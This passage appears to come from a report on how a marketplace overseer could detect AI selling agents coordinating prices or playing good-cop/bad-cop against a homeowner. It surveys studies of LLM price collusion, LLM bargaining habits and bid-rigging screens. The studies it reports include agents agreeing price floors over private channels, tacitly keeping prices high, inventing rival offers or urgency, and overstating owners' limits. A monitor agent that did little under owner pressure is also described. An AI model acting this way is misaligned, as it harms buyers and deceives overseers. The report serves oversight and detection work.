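Fish and colleagues looked for a motive in the agents' written plans. Sentences about price wars were rare, but nearly all expressed a wish to avoid one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound the simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting, the price fell by 0.038. These changes are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that the text affects the agent's pricing.

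Fish and colleagues also measured how each seller responded to the other's prices. With the first wording, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with the seller cutting its own price by about 0.01 in the next round, and the response faded over several rounds. The response was a fifth as large with the second wording. They interpret this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

However, the punishment looks too mild to deter anyone. If both sellers charge 1.80, the demand formula implies that a seller who makes a small price cut for one round gains more than three times what it later loses from the rival's measured response. Larger cuts might have provoked a harsher response, but the average does not show this. The agents may therefore have kept prices high because they expected a price war, whether or not one would have followed. An overseer who waits for heavy retaliation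 could miss such a case.

Fish and colleagues also found that wording affected profits in auctions, where two agents bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Each agent earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value when the instructions pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6 percent when they pointed out that higher bids win more often.

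#### Telling the agents not to coordinate

Results conflict on whether instructing agents not to collude lowers prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two far-sighted agents based on GPT-5-mini charged 57 percent more than the benchmark when they had no such instruction and 29 percent less than the benchmark, barely above cost, when they had one. Garra found that a warning reduced high prices but did not remove them. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

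Garra got better results by changing the sellers' incentives. Expected damages for overcharging brought prices close to the benchmark, and adding another active seller lowered them further. In any case, a marketplace usually cannot see the instructions an installer gives its agent.

### What a private channel adds

The agents in these pricing experiments could communicate only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game played with and without a private channel between agents. Three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With the channel, one agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. An overseer who could read those messages would have little need for a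 statistical test to detect the coordination.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because agents with equal costs also match prices when they compete hard. Anthropic gives no price levels that would distinguish collusion from competition. Anthropic also reports in the same article that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. This tendency could explain part of the matching.

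In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested a market in which both buyers and sellers are language models and the buyers can push back on prices. Each of five sellers had a cost of $80, and each of five buyers valued the good at $100, so a price of $90 would split the gain evenly. In each of 30 rounds, sellers set asking prices and buyers made bids. When a bid met or exceeded an ask, the trade took place at the midpoint between them. In half of the sessions, sellers could also message one another.

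When the sellers could message each other, their written reasoning showed more coordination and their asking prices rose. The average trade price was 90.5 dollars with messages and 87.7 without, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The sellers apparently sold less with messages, and they earned about 451 dollars against 613 without, though these ranges overlap too. Attempts to coordinate can therefore fail, especially if buyers can refuse, as the homeowner can, although she may not know that she should.

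Pressure from the owner changed prices more than messages did. When a note from the chief executive threatened to decommission any seller with poor margins, the average trade price rose to 96.3 dollars. Without the note, an agent that monitored the messages and could restrict them brought the average down to 86.2. With both the note and the monitor, the average was 96.2, so the monitor made almost no difference. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that pressure may simply make each seller reluctant to lower its price. If so, three installers who each demand high margins could produce parallel offers with no coordination among their agents.

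### Sellers that differ from one another

Most of these experiments used copies of one model with identical instructions. Installers would probably buy their agents from different vendors and have different aims. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests several such differences, using sellers based on a small DeepSeek model. Two far-sighted sellers raised prices by 22 percent. The increase was 10 percent when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and 7 percent when both were far-sighted but only one could see the other's past prices. Both results fit the theory, since a short-sighted seller has no reason to fear later punishment and a seller can't punish a price cut it can't see.

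These effects depend on the model. With GPT-5-mini, prices stayed 36 percent above the benchmark when the sellers differed in patience, and 42 percent above it when they differed in what they could see. How an experimenter describes patience may also matter. When Fish and colleagues told both sellers in plain language that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices did not fall, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

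The information agents receive also affects their prices when both agents receive the same information. Bichler and colleagues measured how far prices rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the rise, as did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Changing the form in which the agent stated its price made little difference.

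Adding sellers does not always lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, adding a third seller raised prices from 22 to 36 percent above the benchmark. Prices fell to 11 percent above it with a fourth seller and 3 percent with a fifth. These figures overstate the decline because they all use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as the benchmark. For four sellers in the same market, Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33, so the four-seller average of 1.63 was about 23 percent above the competitive price. With five sellers, the formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31, and even the lowest of the five prices, which averaged 1.51, was about 15 percent above that.

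#### Markets with models from several vendors

Lee's experiment is the most direct test of mixed markets. It used the cheapest current models from four vendors (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model), with reasoning set to the minimum. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs each, and classified the runs by profits and prices in the last 50 rounds. The table shows the number of runs with each outcome for seven of the combinations.

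| Sellers | Profit near monopoly level | Profit partly raised | Profit near competitive level | Price far above monopoly level | Price below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four Gemini | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Four DeepSeek | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Four GPT | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
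| One of each | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of model mattered more than whether the market was mixed. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Two Gemini sellers raised profits in a market with two DeepSeek sellers, while the market with one seller of each model was the most clearly competitive. Lee made seven comparisons between a mixed market and uniform markets of the same models. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the result for the market with one seller of each model remained significant, and only on one of two tests.

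The GPT markets show why an overseer should not rely on prices alone. Prices there drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so many buyers left that the sellers earned less on average than they would have under competition. Because the sellers did not gain jointly, this was not coordination as defined at the outset.

Opening prices explain much of the difference between the models. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped falling after that. But in four of the runs with only Gemini sellers, the price settled at 3.00, even though all the sellers would have earned more at a lower price.

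The sellers' later behaviour also gives the sceptics some support. In Lee's market, a seller that undercuts three rivals at the monopoly price can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round, while competition would leave it with 0.08. By the formula used for the heating case, the threat of lasting punishment deters this if δ is at least 0.54. But after round 30, Gemini sellers cut their price only 22 percent of the time when a rival had newly undercut them, and Claude sellers only 18 percent, so they were not reliably punishing rivals. They had responded to about half of such cuts in the early rounds, so rivals may have learned to expect retaliation even though it later became rare, or may simply have stopped looking for better prices.

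### How likely coordination is before any test

An overseer should start from the circumstances of the case, because the frequency of high prices varied too much in these experiments to give one probability for every group. High prices appeared in nearly every run for some models and in about half or fewer for others, and a change of wording raised the share in Garra's experiment from 29 to 76 percent.

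Suppose the three installers rent their agents from one vendor, and the agents see one another's quotes and compete for hundreds of homes. If their model resembles the Claude or Gemini models in Lee's experiment, offers above the competitive price are more likely than not, even if no installer wants them. If the agents run on different models and the marketplace keeps quotes private, the starting probability should be considerably lower. A private channel between the agents should raise it, since the agents in Anthropic's game needed only three rounds to agree on price floors.

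Two corrections lower the estimate for coordination. Some runs with high prices probably reflect sellers that had stopped exploring, so the share of such runs overstates how often agents coordinate. The simulated sellers also met the same rivals for hundreds of rounds at constant costs, which makes a stable high price easier to reach than among installers with busy and idle weeks. But Lee used the cheapest models with little reasoning, and stronger ones may find profitable strategies more easily.

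### Different roles without an agreement

Most of this evidence concerns parallel conduct, but a few experiments come closer to the division of roles in good-cop/bad-cop. Bichler and colleagues describe a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, in which one agent holds a high price while another sells just below it. In one run, the first agent charged the highest permitted price in each of the last 100 rounds. The second matched that price in two thirds of those rounds and went one step lower in the other third, winning every customer. Together they earned 98 percent of a monopolist's profit, and the second agent took 66 percent of that profit.

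This was a single run, and a formula decided what the buyers bought, so the high price had no psychological effect on them. But Lee found a similar split across 20 runs. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and the DeepSeek sellers earned more. The sellers did not pay each other. If A keeps quoting high prices and earns little while B earns well just below it, an overseer should consider that the two models may simply have different pricing tendencies.

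Among pricing studies, the closest parallel to a real division of roles is a simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026). It modelled an online shop, six sellers and an AI agent that shops for consumers. The shop set how much a product's rank in the list depended on seller payments rather than quality, and it could also award badges and add decoy products. The sellers chose how much to pay and how manipulative to make their descriptions. Both sides used Q-learning, and neither saw the other's strategy. The AI shopper followed a fixed formula with biases that researchers have measured in language models, especially a preference for products near the top of the list.

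Affonso measured consumers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When only the shop learned, this gain fell by 27.0 percent compared with a fair market. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6 percent, because the best sellers could afford the most persuasive descriptions and the shop still ranked products by quality. When both learned, it fell by 37.1 percent, more than the 17.4 percent loss from adding the two separate effects. The shop put paying sellers where the AI shopper was most likely to choose them, and the manipulative descriptions then worked better.

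Affonso calls this tacit collusion, but it does not meet the definition of coordination used here, because each side pursued only its own profit and gained from its strategy whatever the other did. Harsh and mild selling agents might similarly develop complementary roles by separately learning what works on buyers. The simulation cannot show whether they would do so with a homeowner, because its target was an AI shopper with fixed biases, whereas a person can become suspicious and walk away.

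## How language models bargain, and which of their habits look like coordination

If agents A, B and C open at the same figure, concede at the same pace and use the same phrases, an overseer has to compare them with unconnected language models to judge whether they are coordinating. The price-setting experiments can't provide that comparison because nobody haggles in them. But researchers have run many thousands of negotiations in which each model bargains only for its own side. Nearly all of these set one model against another, so they are better evidence of how agents bargain than of how a homeowner would respond.

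### First offers and concessions

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, 100 times per model, with copies of the same model as buyer and seller. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. For all four models, the buyer's anchor was typically $225,000. In an earlier experiment with the same house, human buyers' anchors were typically $230,500 and human sellers' $229,500, close to the midpoint between the two limits.

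Four buyers picked the same figure, perhaps because they had all read it in their instructions. The prompts that Shah and colleagues print for a later set of runs give the buyer that figure, 225,000, as its target price, and the main prompts may have done the same. This explanation is simpler than a leak, which an overseer might suspect because the figure was also the seller's private limit.

The match is also less exact than it looks. Each figure is a median, and the middle half of the runs spread over about 2,000 dollars. Nor is it strictly a first offer. Shah and colleagues fit a curve to each party's offers,

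y = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the round, y the offer, d the level around which the offers move, b half of the total movement, a the pace and c the timing. They call d the anchor and sometimes describe it as the opening offer. But the human buyers' d is above the human sellers', and a buyer who opened above the seller's price would have had a deal at once.

The curve also gives a party's fastest rate of concession, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical value was between 0.47 and 0.51 for sellers on all four models, and 0.51 for human sellers. Similar concession schedules among A, B and C would be weak evidence of a link, because unconnected sellers already have similar peak rates.

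Independent agents can also hold firm without good reason. When Shah and colleagues gave one side better alternatives or more time, the models barely responded to the change, and some sellers in a weak position still opened at the top of the range. If A refuses to move after the homeowner reports a cheaper quote, its model may simply be bad at recognising a weak position.

A single line in a prompt can make selling agents open high. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had two copies of a model haggle twice over each of 161 products from online classified listings, for 322 negotiations per condition. In one condition, the prompt told the seller to open above its target price but named no figure. All four models tested this way sold for more. With GPT-4o, the average price rose from 61 to 98 percent of the way from the seller's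 minimum to its target. Any installer might write such a line, and if three did so separately, their agents would all open high without coordinating.

Erratic offers can also look like coordination, since agents could hide signals in the amounts they bid. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480. Such reversals occurred mainly in smaller models, so a strange sequence of bids from a small model is more likely to be poor bargaining than a hidden signal.

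### A hard seller and a soft one, from different vendors

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, most of them newer than those above, in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer who knew whether demand would be high or low negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds. In theory, rational parties would need 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. The strongest models haggled longest, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest, so prolonged haggling may only mean that whoever installed the agent paid for a better model.

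In 19.2 percent of negotiations between models of the weakest tier, one party accepted a contract that lost it money, although its prompt forbade this. The strongest models never did so against copies of themselves, and did so in 3 of 1,440 negotiations with another vendor's strongest model, each time with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. An overseer who sees an agent act against its own installer's interest should therefore find out how capable the agent is before looking for a hidden payment. Low capability is a less convincing explanation when the agent is a seller, because sellers accepted a loss in only 1.4 percent of negotiations when models of all tiers bargained with copies of themselves.

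Liang and Xu also paired the strongest model from each vendor with the other two and with itself. The table shows the average percentage of the joint gain that the seller kept, calculated from the shares they report.

| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 46 | 41 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57 | 46 | 39 |
| Qwen3-Max | 34 | 21 | 9 |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairings. Its rank as a seller is due to its opponents, since it faced the softer GPT buyer while GPT faced the tougher Gemini buyer. Against the same buyer, GPT and Gemini sellers did about equally well, and Qwen sellers did much worse.

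If the 4,000 pounds in the heating case were divided as in the first column, agents on these three models would sell at about 8,480, 8,280 and 7,340 pounds. The homeowner would meet two hard bargainers and a mild one, even though nobody had assigned those roles. But this gap of about 1,100 pounds is much smaller than the 3,500 between A's 13,000 and B's 9,500, so different vendors can explain some contrast between agents, but not every contrast.

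Instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side lost by waiting. Buyers kept 71 percent of the gain when the seller was the impatient side, and 40 percent when the buyer was. Three installers who each tell their agents there is no hurry may get three stubborn agents. Still, patience, model tier, buyer type and the order of offers together explained only 15 percent of the variation in how deals divided the gain. Individual negotiations differ widely even under fixed conditions, so an overseer needs to observe many of them to establish what is normal.

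### The same model with and without its owner

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent baseline. It covers 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games on eight models, with games such as selling a bicycle, agreeing a service contract and dividing camping supplies. In some runs, an agent had only a written description of what its owner wanted. In others, it could consult the owner, played by another language model.

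Agents opened more aggressively on average when an owner was present, though not in every game. They conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. They made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 without an owner. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent without an owner. For example, one owner called a price a strong target but not a hard minimum, and the agent told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable".

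If agent A's installer answers its questions all day while agent B's installer never logs in, A may look like the bad cop even though both run on the same model. For the same reason, a marketplace that measures normal behaviour by testing agents without their owners will probably set too mild a baseline, and ordinary agents will then look suspiciously tough.

Some agents made up reasons for the other side to hurry. One threatened to turn to other buyers when the game had none. Such baseless urgency was rare, appearing in 0.9 percent of runs with an owner and 0.2 percent without. In the house sale, Shah and colleagues found that the model o4-mini made up an alternative offer 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people. So if B tells the homeowner about a strict manager or a rival customer, B may have invented the story without coordinating with other agents.

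### Harsh and friendly agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations with one another over the price of a chair or table, a rental contract or a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth and for dominance, defined as how firmly the agent was instructed to press its own interests.

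Warm agents reached deals more often. Dominant agents captured more value when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to fail to reach one. These are correlations, because the participants chose the tone themselves, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

The participants' expectations are as useful to an overseer as the result. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many of them expected a ruthless agent to do best. Installers will presumably disagree about this too, so a homeowner could meet one harsh agent and one friendly one because their owners have different views on how to sell. The harsh agent could then lose customers because its owner was wrong.

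Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is rude. Sellers who coordinate put the homeowner in this position, so they should lose fewer deals by being harsh than competing sellers would.

Tone may also matter less than the prices an owner sets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less. An overseer comparing a harsh agent with a mild one should therefore check the prices each owner set before attributing a price gap to tactics.

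### Why people are a poor benchmark for models

Old negotiations with human tradespeople could mislead a marketplace that uses them as its picture of how independent sellers bargain. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides, but each player knew only their own values. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of language models, and with groups of programs written for the game that estimated other players' values from the offers those players accepted or refused.

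In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent of the largest possible joint gain, and groups of people achieved 59 percent. People tended to propose trading equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and its copies usually accepted. Comparing only the final gains would have missed this difference, and comparing GPT-4o's offers with people's would have flagged GPT-4o as abnormal.

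The special programs gained the most, between 74 and 80 percent across all versions, by making selfish offers that others often refused. Frequent refusals can therefore be part of a good independent strategy, which makes them weaker evidence of good-cop/bad-cop. But these programs profited from the offers that others accepted, so their strategy would not explain A's behaviour if A quotes 13,000 pounds to homeowner after homeowner and almost never sells.

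GPT-4o's generosity may not carry over to the heating case, because the model is old and Qian and colleagues put only one kind of player in each group, so they did not test how people and models bargain with each other.

### Whether people notice a worse deal

Anthropic's Project Deal came close to testing whether an overseer could wait for complaints instead of making all these comparisons. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. The agents bargained without consulting the people they represented.

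For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large amounts in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Participants then rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus results. If the model had made no difference to their preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three.

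The participants could see the results of all four runs side by side. A homeowner sees only her own deal, so she has less evidence, but she spends thousands of pounds and does the bargaining herself, which may make her more alert. The participants were also colleagues trading small items, and they were disadvantaged by a weak representative rather than by sellers working together.

The good-cop/bad-cop tactic could reduce complaints, because it gives the buyer a sense of success. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 of their negotiations closely. In 32 of them, GPT-4o buyers reported higher satisfaction when the seller had opened high, although prices were higher. In one case, the buyer of a flat agreed to 2,450 dollars instead of 2,150 but rated the process and the relationship better. The researchers suggest that the buyer saw the reduction from the seller's first price as a success. These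 ratings are a model's answers to a questionnaire, so they are only weak evidence of how people feel. But together with Project Deal, they give an overseer little reason to treat a lack of complaints as a sign of fair prices.

### When copies choose the same words

Identical wording looks like strong evidence of a link. If three strangers each had one chance in a hundred of using a certain phrase, all three would use it one time in a million. Copies of one model are different. In the experiment where 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, three agents picked at random would all have had that name with a probability of

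18/30 × 17/29 × 16/28 ≈ 0.20.

Even if coordinating agents always used the same phrase, a match this common among copies would be only five times as likely with coordination as without it.

The branch-name agents all started at the same time, but copies of a model also make the same choices in separate runs, where they cannot see each other's work. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In the heating case, A, B and C might all call 9,500 pounds "a fair price for quality work" because they are copies of the same model.

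Agents may also change their behavior at the same time. When Anthropic's agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other, which lowered their rewards. Agents that change course at the same moment may therefore be copies making the same mistake, and without a joint gain their conduct is not coordination.

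Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on one model. Matches should then be rarer, and each should be stronger evidence of coordination, so an overseer needs to know which model each agent uses and how much their instructions have in common. If three different models with unrelated prompts produced the same sentence, it would be much harder to explain without coordination than if three copies of one model did.

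The same tendency makes a division of roles more suspicious. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each make something impressive. More than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, although they could have talked and divided the work. If copies with similar instructions tend to make the same choice, it is unlikely to be chance when one is always harsh and another always mild, though their owners may have given them different instructions.

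### The experiment that is missing

A narrow search of research preprints found no experiment in which several coordinating language models bargain against one paid human, though such a study may exist elsewhere. Each of the closest studies lacks an essential part of this setup.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people, in groups of three, play chip-trading games like the one Qian and colleagues used. Players could let an AI agent act for them in one game, get its advice in another, and have it comment on their plans in a third. Each agent served its own user, so no two worked together against a third player. When some players let an agent act for them, the gains of those without help rose by 21.6 percent, because the agents proposed better trades. This shows that independent agents can benefit the people they bargain with. But the chip game leaves much room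 for trades that help both sides, whereas any cut in the heating price directly reduces what the installer receives.

Liang and Xu describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with language-model suppliers. Each person was paired with one model, which had no other model to coordinate with. Song and colleagues set up to five agents against one person, but on matters of opinion, with no money at stake.

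Nobody yet knows how much more a person pays when the sellers coordinate, or whether she is more likely to suspect coordinating sellers than to suspect independent ones. Nobody knows either whether the harsh agent has to go first when she knows that both agents are software.

The evidence on sellers that don't coordinate also has a gap. The selling studies in this section mostly pair one seller with one buyer, but the homeowner has three sellers and can show each of them the others' quotes. Rivals should undercut one another in that situation, and one-to-one negotiations can't show how quickly language models do so or where they stop. An overseer who used prices from those negotiations as the competitive benchmark would probably set it too high and miss some groups that coordinate.

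## Collecting records and screening offers for suspicious patterns

An overseer without a reliable benchmark price for three sellers and one buyer can still study how the offers relate to one another. Economists do this with screens, which are statistics computed from bids or prices. Screens flag cases for closer study but don't prove coordination. Economists developed many of them for public procurement, where each firm typically sends the buyer one sealed bid and the lowest bid wins. Screens depend on records that an ordinary marketplace may not keep.

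### What to record

Suppose the homeowner buys from B for 9,400 pounds after A has quoted 12,000 and C 12,300. A marketplace that stores only completed sales would have no record of the two quotes that made 9,400 look cheap. The marketplace needs to record every offer and when it was made, including those the homeowner rejected and those an agent revised or withdrew.

Withdrawn offers matter because a group can also use a very low price to drive away competitors. *Identifying Cartels in Electronic Procurement Auctions* (Efimov, 2024) describes a Russian case from December 2019 in which four firms divided the roles in an open auction, where bidders watch the price fall. Two firms cut the price by 76 and 81 percent within seconds of each other, although neither meant to take the contract. Their partners stayed within 1 percent of the starting price. Honest bidders had no reason to continue,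 and anyone who saw only the falling price would have thought the firms were competing hard. In the heating case, A could quote 5,500 pounds, wait until the homeowner had turned the other installers away, and then withdraw, leaving her with B.

The table lists the records an overseer would want and the explanations on which each one mainly bears.

| Record | What it can reveal | Explanations it bears on |
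|---|---|---|
| Every offer, revision, rejection and withdrawal | The pattern that the screens measure | All five |
| Time of each request and reply, and who made contact first | Whether one agent waits for another | Independence or any form of coordination |
| Which rival offers each agent could see | Whether an agent could respond to a rival without a message | Tacit coordination |
| House size, travel distance, equipment prices, installer's workload | Whether high offers follow high costs | Independence, common cause |
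| Model, version, vendor, shared prompts and data suppliers | Why unconnected agents might match | Common cause |
| Owner, bank account and contact details | Whether separate sellers are one business | Common control |
| Payments and referrals between owners | Whether somebody makes up a harsh seller's lost profit | Explicit agreement |

It is useful to record each model's version as well as its name. If three agents raise their offers on the day their vendor releases an update, the update is the simplest explanation. A record of what each agent could see is just as useful, because a correlation between two agents' quotes is harder to explain if neither could see the other's.

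Costs are the hardest item to obtain, and asking for them is risky. Imhof and Wallimann (2021) warn in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* that requesting information about firms can alert a cartel, whose members may then destroy evidence. The paper's screens need only the bids and the bidders' identities. A marketplace can start with those and use the house's size and location as a rough guide to cost.

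### Three sets of offers

Three invented sets of offers show how differently two common screens behave.

| Set | Offers in pounds | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 8,000, 8,500, 9,700 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Parallel | 9,400, 9,500, 9,600 | 1% | 1.4 |
| Role-playing | 9,400, 12,000, 12,300 | 14% | 12 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the offers divided by their mean. The gap ratio is the difference between the two lowest offers divided by the standard deviation of the losing offers. *On suspicious tracks* (Wallimann and Sticher, 2023) gives the formulas for both. In the role-playing set, the mean is 11,233 pounds and the standard deviation is 1,595 pounds, so the coefficient of variation is 14 percent. The two lowest offers are 2,600 pounds apart and the standard deviation of the two losing offers is 212 pounds, so the gap ratio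 is about 12.

An overseer who screens only for low variation would flag the parallel set and rate the role-playing set as the most competitive of the three. The gap ratio flags the role-playing set because the two harsh agents' offers are close together and B's is far from both. But it misses the parallel set, so the overseer needs both statistics.

Neither is conclusive for a single home. With three offers, the gap ratio is √2 times the lower gap divided by the upper gap. If independent sellers' offers were equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the lower gap would be at least r times the upper gap with probability 1 / (1 + r). In the role-playing set, r is 2,600 / 300, or about 8.7, so independent sellers would produce a gap ratio this high about one time in ten. Over 60 homes, the overseer should expect about six such cases by chance. Twenty would be very hard to attribute to chance,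 though the installers' costs might still explain them.

In haggling, unlike sealed bidding, each agent may make several offers, so it makes sense to compute the screens twice, once for first offers and once for last ones. Independent sellers may open far apart and then close the gap as they undercut one another. If A and C are there only to make B's offers look cheap, they have no reason to lower theirs.

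### What screens found in real cartels

#### Bids that are too close together

A cartel's members know one another's bids, and a designated loser only needs to bid above the winner, so rigged bids are often close together. Wallimann and Sticher list several studies in which the coefficient of variation fell while a cartel was active, including Abrantes-Metz and colleagues' *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006).

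To build a simple tool for procurement managers, Wallimann and Sticher used 1,057 tenders from three Swiss construction cartels, about half of them rigged. From several screens, their program selected only the coefficient of variation and flagged a tender when this fell below 5.3 percent. This rule classified 80 percent of the test tenders correctly. When they applied it to 1,206 tenders of the Swiss Federal Railways, it flagged 130, and they saw no sign of a large cartel. The parallel set's coefficient of variation is well below the 5.3 percent threshold, while the other two sets are above it.

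The cutoff between colluding and competing groups does not transfer well from one market to another. In Imhof and Wallimann's data, the typical coefficient in Switzerland was 3.4 percent for colluding groups and 6.8 percent for competing ones. In Okinawa the figures were 1.1 and 3.2 percent, and in Turin 10 and 31 percent. Bids from competing groups in Okinawa were therefore slightly more alike than bids from colluding groups in Switzerland. Imhof and Wallimann recommend looking for a fall in the coefficient relative to a market's own normal level, and suggest investigating further if it falls by half.

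The normal level also depends on which models the AI agents use. An overseer should therefore compare each group with others that have the same mix of models, and treat a low coefficient as informative only if the comparison groups vary more.

#### Groups of three firms

Imhof and Wallimann screened groups of firms instead of single tenders. For each group of three firms, they found every tender in which all three had bid and dropped the other firms' bids. They computed nine screens from the three remaining bids in each tender, then took the mean, median, minimum and maximum of each screen across the tenders, which gave 36 numbers per group. They trained four machine-learning methods on groups that they knew to be guilty or innocent and tested them on groups that they had held back.

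The methods classified 92 to 95 percent of the groups correctly in Okinawa, 87 to 91 percent in Switzerland and 85 to 90 percent in Italy. Half of the groups in each test had colluded. In a marketplace where few groups collude, a much smaller share of the flagged groups would be guilty than in these tests.

We also can't infer much about good-cop/bad-cop tactics from the accuracy, because the three most useful screens measured nearly the same thing. The first two were the coefficient of variation and the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest bid divided by the lowest. The third was a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. By the formula that Wallimann and Sticher print, it is close to the inverse of the coefficient of variation, although it is supposed to measure how far the bids depart from an even distribution. For the parallel set, both the statistic and 1 divided by the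 coefficient are about 95.

When Imhof and Wallimann kept only the screens for lopsided bids, such as the gap ratio, accuracy on the Swiss data fell to about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They think it fell because a group of three often leaves out the firm the cartel had chosen to win. Groups of four include that firm more often, and using them raised the accuracy of the full method by 2 to 4 percentage points. If A, B and C are the whole group, the winner is always among them, so the gap ratio may do better than it did on the Swiss data.

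#### An honest seller among the others

An independent seller's offer can mask a cartel in these statistics. If a fourth installer, D, quotes 10,600 pounds in the role-playing case, B still makes the sale at 9,400, but the difference between the two lowest offers shrinks to 1,200, the standard deviation of the losing offers rises to 907, and the gap ratio falls from 12 to 1.3.

Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020) studied this problem in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, using data from two Swiss cartels that sometimes bid against outsiders. In tenders with outsiders, an earlier method with two fixed thresholds caught only 8 to 14 percent of the rigged cases. They computed the screens for every possible subgroup of three or four bids in a tender and trained a program on summaries of the results. It classified 67 to 84 percent of such tenders correctly,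 depending on the sample, compared with 61 to 77 percent for a similar program that didn't use subgroups.

Four installers form four subgroups of three, one of which is A, B and C, with its ratio of 12. Checking all four makes it more likely that at least one will have a high ratio by chance, so the overseer should look for the same three agents standing out over many homes.

#### Winners that stand alone

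Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found a large-scale version of the isolated low offer. They studied about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. For each bid they computed

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price,

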